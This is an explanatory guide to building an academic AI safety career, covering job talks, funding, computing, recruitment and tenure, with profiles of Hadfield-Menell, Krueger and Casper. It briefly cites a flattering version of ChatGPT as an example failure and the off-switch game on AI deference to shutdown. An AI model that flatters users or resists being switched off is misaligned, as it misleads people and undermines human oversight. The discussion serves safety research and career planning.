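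A safety candidate could begin with a failure that any computer scientist would recognise, then state the general problem and explain what each past project contributed to solving it. A reader shouldn't need to accept a particular forecast about AI to see why the work matters. The future plans should name likely funders and include both longer-term projects and a first project that a new professor could start with one or two students. Someone applying to both computer-science and policy schools, as Casper did, will probably need two versions.

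### The job talk

The closest thing to a public example is *The Value Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk that Hadfield-Menell gave to Princeton's computer-science department in February 2020, in the final year of his doctorate. Princeton listed it as a colloquium, but the timing suggests it was a job talk.

His abstract opens with the method of specifying an objective and then optimising for it, which most of the audience would have used. He notes that AI shares this method with statistics, control theory, operations research and economics. He then suggests judging an AI system by how well it optimises for *our* objectives instead, and adds that mismatches between what designers want and what they specify are already routine. The abstract doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or even the off-switch game, which he had described two years earlier as a simple model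 of "an existential risk setting".

In the technical part he presented two connected results, starting with a simple case in which a designer writes down an imperfect objective and the robot treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. He then generalised this to the full assistance game and discussed algorithms for solving it. This order lets non-specialists follow at least the first result. His plans ranged from home robots and content recommendation to a theory of AI regulation, in which society as a whole is trying to align AI.

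A candidate with a similar result could show the off-switch table on one slide, then show what changes when the person in the example makes mistakes. Simple versions need care, though, because a theorist in the audience might well notice an error. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a funder's profile of Hadfield-Menell, claims that the only solution is to convince the AI that the human is perfectly rational, but in the example above, deferring is still the best choice when the person is wrong 30% of the time.

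General advice on delivery applies to safety talks too. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search* recommends using large fonts and little text, and deciding in advance when each section should end. It also suggests visiting the least-preferred university first, for practice, and doing a mock interview with a professor from another area. For a talk of about 45 minutes, a reasonable plan is ten minutes on the problem, 25 on results and up to ten on future work. If time runs short, cutting a result is better than cutting the future plans, because the department is hiring the candidate for their future work.

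Some professors will ask whether the risk is science fiction. It helps to start with a failure that has already happened, such as the flattering version of ChatGPT that Casper uses as an example, and then explain why it could be worse in a more capable system. A candidate who thinks AI could cause human extinction should say so if asked, and explain their reasons and uncertainty. Casper told Shapira that he puts the chance of doom at 5% to 10%, an estimate that some people would consider pessimistic and others optimistic.

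Others will ask why people can't simply switch a dangerous system off, and a candidate can answer briefly with the off-switch game. A harder question is whether a system that keeps asking for permission would be useful. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that always went away when told to but annoyed people by constantly offering help. He said AI systems can be too deferential for the market and companies will respond to this. A candidate can admit that safety has this drawback and then explain how their research would reduce it.

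## Building a safety research group before tenure

A new professor usually starts with an office and a start-up package but no research group. At a university like MIT, they then have about seven years to recruit doctoral students, get access to computing resources, win outside grants and publish enough to earn tenure, while also teaching.

### The start-up package and the first students

A candidate negotiates the start-up package between receiving an offer and accepting it. The money typically pays for the first few students, equipment, travel and some summer salary. It often expires after a few years, by which time the professor needs grants to replace it. Hadfield-Menell, Krueger and Casper don't appear to have published the terms of their packages. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) notes that private universities typically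 offer more than public ones. The amount also depends on the kind of research. A candidate whose experiments need many GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should work out their cost before negotiating, because it is much harder to ask for more after signing.

In the United States, departments admit doctoral students, but professors usually have to find the money to pay them. Zhong (2025), an AI researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote a useful general account of his first year. He delayed his start by a year to recruit students and write his first grant application. When he asked other professors how to choose students, most told him to trust his gut. He looks at research experience, papers and letters, then interviews people mainly to see whether they would fit in. He also warns them that a new lab has no senior students to learn from, so they will have to lead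 their own projects.

Safety professors may find willing students more easily than most professors do. Saphra told Transformer that academia was "not hurting for students". Paying those students is probably harder than finding them.

### Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group is part of the larger Embodied Intelligence Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). This probably helps a small safety group by giving its students colleagues in neighbouring fields from the start. Hadfield-Menell describes three lines of research: examining the insides of AI models, learning reliably from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee AI.

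The papers on the Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* list are even more varied. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) extends his doctoral work to cases where nobody can list in advance everything a person might want. A 2022 paper shows how formal contracts can help AI agents cooperate when each would otherwise gain by acting selfishly. Other papers cover copyright, recommendation systems and how companies' choices affect the misuse of AI-generated video.

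Casper did his doctorate in this group and co-authored 20 of the 31 papers it lists for 2022 to 2025. At least two of those have more than 20 authors, so the count exaggerates his share of the work. Still, one productive student can clearly do a lot to shape a young group's direction. Casper's 2022 papers were mostly about attacking and interpreting neural networks. By 2024 he was leading a paper, co-authored by Krueger and Hadfield-Menell among others, arguing that auditors need more access to a model than the ability to send it questions. He therefore seems to have contributed a good deal to the group's turn towards policy, which will have to continue without him now that he is at Harvard.

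Hadfield-Menell asks prospective students to fill in an interest form instead of emailing him, because he can't answer everyone fairly. He generally doesn't meet applicants outside the normal admissions process.

In November 2022, 16 months after he started, he became one of the first 15 AI2050 Early Career Fellows. The fellowship paid up to $300,000 over two years, according to Schmidt Futures (2022), the philanthropic organisation that ran it. AI2050 describes his project as building systems that manage their uncertainty about what people want as their influence on the world grows. A student at a private American university could plausibly cost a grant $90,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overheads. At that rate, $300,000 would support fewer than two students for two years, which is useful but not enough for the whole group.

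### Krueger's group at Cambridge

Krueger relied on donors from the start. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks, announced a $200,000 grant for his new group in its grant report *May 2021* (2021). The money was for doctoral students and computing. His offer from Cambridge had come after many deadlines for student funding, and international students in Britain had few other options. The lab he was joining had around two GPUs per student, spread across small servers and workstations. A student there confirmed that the shortage limited the experiments people could run.

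Other donors soon gave more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million for the group from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years. The Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to recover up to $120,000 of its grant if the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money. If every grant arrived in full, Krueger had about $1.33 million after that repayment, more than four times the maximum value of Hadfield-Menell's fellowship. He probably needed donors more than Hadfield-Menell did, because British universities generally offer smaller start-up packages than rich American ones.

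Adam Gleave, a former CHAI student who later founded the nonprofit FAR AI, wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's case for the grant. He estimated that graduates of a safety lab would save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading and clarifying their ideas. He thought the largest benefit, though one of the least certain, was that such a lab could recruit students from outside the AI safety community and change the minds of senior colleagues. His main worry was that Krueger might spend unrestricted money on a student the fund would not have chosen. But unrestricted money would also let Krueger make quick offers to students facing deadlines elsewhere, and he had a strong incentive to choose good ones.

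Krueger encouraged his seven doctoral students to lead their own research instead of setting a shared agenda for them, as Trazzi (2023) reported in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*. This suits independent students and a field that changes quickly. But it makes it harder for students to build on each other's work, and a professor can't easily be an expert on seven different projects.

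### Collaborators from a mentoring programme

Casper, who is just starting at Harvard, also finds collaborators by mentoring in MATS, a training programme that lasts a few months. He looks for people who have taught themselves what a project required and taken research from idea to publication. Above all, he wants each project to have a clear plan for how it would reduce harm. MATS also lists Krueger as a mentor.

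This gives a new professor help before the first doctoral students are ready, and a chance to work with someone who might later apply for a PhD. The programme has also already done much of the screening, because places are competitive. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. But a few months is too short for many projects, and a tenure committee will probably be more interested in the professor's own doctoral students.

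### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding for technical AI safety has grown quickly. Open Philanthropy made $40 million in technical safety grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, with further growth in 2026, according to its late-2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. This money goes to nonprofits and independent researchers as well as professors. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, had only three people making these grants and admitted that it had to triage proposals aggressively. A good proposal from someone the staff don't know could easily fail because they lack the time to investigate it.

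Schmidt Sciences, which now runs AI2050, is the other obvious place to apply. Its 2025 fellowships gave 28 researchers more than $18 million in total, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), or an average of about $640,000 each. It also invited proposals on trustworthy AI by May 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes two tiers for projects lasting one to three years, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to more than $5 million. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* (2026) explains that the first aim was to understand why the most advanced models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. At $90,000 per student per year, $1 million would pay for three students for three years and leave $190,000 for computing.

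Smaller sources have more restrictions. *Grantmaking*, a page on FAR AI's site, describes the organisation's $12 million pool for academics and independent researchers, but an expert has to nominate them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. It accepts applications only from incorporated organisations, so a professor would need the university or a charity to apply. Coefficient Giving also offers grants averaging around $300,000 for training and community-building, but these are not primarily for research (UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* has the terms).

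Governments offer less funding specifically for safety. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million with grants of up to £1 million. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so an American professor will usually have to compete for grants from general programmes. The best known for new professors is the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, which has usually paid at least $400,000 over five years.

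MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025) lists the awards of seven junior professors, including Hadfield-Menell. Two had the National Science Foundation's early-career award, one had an Air Force award for young investigators, and Hadfield-Menell had the privately funded AI2050 fellowship. This is a small sample, but private money seems to have given him some of the support that his colleagues got from federal money. A few donors now support much of the field, so a professor who relies on them could lose several grants at once if their priorities change.

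New professors should expect to write many applications. Zhong wrote about ten in his first year, while most of his colleagues wrote two to four a year. He says his applications improved when he stopped explaining all the details of his work and started addressing what the reader wanted to know.

### Computing

Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. No grant to a new professor is close to that size. Gleave, who had argued for academic safety labs in 2021, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Such projects also need a large team of well-paid engineers, whereas a professor mostly has students who each need a thesis of their own.

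Krueger put more emphasis on access to the best models, which are closed to outsiders. He said many researchers feel they have to join a company to study them. Some feel their work is less relevant without that access. But Transformer found that some company employees have little more access than academics do, so a researcher who leaves a university for this reason should ask exactly what access the job includes.

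Much safety research needs far less computing. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a fairly small model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On the original test, the model seemed to have forgotten them, but the group could still extract much of what it knew. Casper's projects on AI incidents and on loopholes in laws need hardly any GPUs. Theory, surveys of company practice and tests of publicly available models are also feasible.

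The main drawback of studying small or old models is that the results may not hold for the best ones. This is a bigger problem for researchers who claim that a safety method works than for those trying to show that one fails, since one clear failure is enough to show that a method isn't reliable.

Zhong spends most of his grant money on servers and GPUs and the rest on students. That makes sense for a lab that runs experiments constantly, but the machines will be out of date within a few years. A safety professor with varied projects might do better to rent computing as needed.

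### Losing people to companies

Transformer estimates that the average computer-science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Universities also lose prospective professors to industry. Zellers, for example, chose OpenAI over his faculty offers. The safety researchers Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer went from CHAI to OpenAI. Even an established professor, Anca Dragan, who was one of Hadfield-Menell's advisers at Berkeley, took leave to lead safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind.

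A professor who wants safer AI may be glad when students graduate and join the companies that build it. Zhong counts a student collaborator's job at OpenAI among the year's successes. It is much more harmful when a student leaves halfway through a PhD, or when a professor leaves and several students need a new supervisor.

Professors can't match AI companies' pay, but they can offer more freedom. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers before publication, and said it affected which projects people would start. The freedom of a university group will appeal most to students who want to publish criticism of AI companies.

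### The tenure review

At MIT, a professor can normally serve eight years without tenure. MIT's *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty* requires only satisfactory progress for promotion to associate professor, but requires "first-rank status" for tenure. Hadfield-Menell, who started in 2021, was promoted to associate professor without tenure in July 2025. His eight years would end in 2029. Jacob Andreas, who works on language models in the same department, joined in 2019 and received tenure in July 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* (2026).

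MIT's School of Science, which is not Hadfield-Menell's school, gives more detail in *Information on the School of Science's standards and processes for faculty promotions*. Candidates for tenure must be leaders in their field, nationally and internationally. The review normally takes place in the seventh year, and anyone who fails has one more year to find another job. The review requires at least 12 letters from outside MIT, written by tenured professors or people of equivalent standing, and some must come from people who have not mentored or collaborated with the candidate.

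Getting many outside letters for promotion could be a problem for someone who works only on AI safety, because few tenured professors specialise in it and many leading researchers work at companies or nonprofits. A professor who also publishes in robotics or machine learning has many more potential referees. Amato and colleagues recommend only four or five letters for promotion and urge universities to accept some from industry and government researchers. A new professor should ask early whether their department accepts such letters.

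Policy work counts for less than research in most computer-science departments. Amato and colleagues classify advising governments as service, which reviewers consider but which rarely makes up for a weak publication record. MIT EECS did credit Hadfield-Menell with outreach to policymakers, policy briefs and international dialogues on AI safety, but he had also published heavily and taught programming, robotics and a seminar on alignment. At a policy school, Casper may instead have to explain his technical papers to people who don't read machine-learning research.

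Speed is another source of conflict. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for research on the latest models. But peer-reviewed conferences are the main place to publish for tenure, and *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) notes that they often accept fewer than 20% of papers. Researchers usually compromise by posting a paper online immediately and also submitting it to a conference. Hadfield-Menell's group lists a conference for only one of its eight papers from 2025, although the list may omit later acceptances.

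This compromise works less well for a ten-page brief that a legislator needs next week. *Unique Considerations* recommends counting datasets, benchmarks and even law briefs as research contributions, but universities don't have to follow it. Someone without tenure should probably write briefs for legislators mainly when they can draw on a finished paper.

Breadth can also hurt. Amato and colleagues warn that researchers who work across disciplines may be respected in several communities without being prominent in any. A record that runs from reward learning to copyright could draw that objection. They suggest that the department put in writing how it will evaluate an interdisciplinary researcher, and that candidates explain what they contributed to papers with many authors. Both are easier to do in the first year than in the sixth.

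Reviewers also increasingly look at how professors treat their students. The School of Science collects confidential feedback from at least five people the candidate has supervised or worked with, and it looks for repeated early departures from the group. A professor whose students keep leaving for AI companies before they finish would need to explain why. Zhong spends up to half an hour every Monday updating a record of everything that might count towards his yearly reports and tenure.
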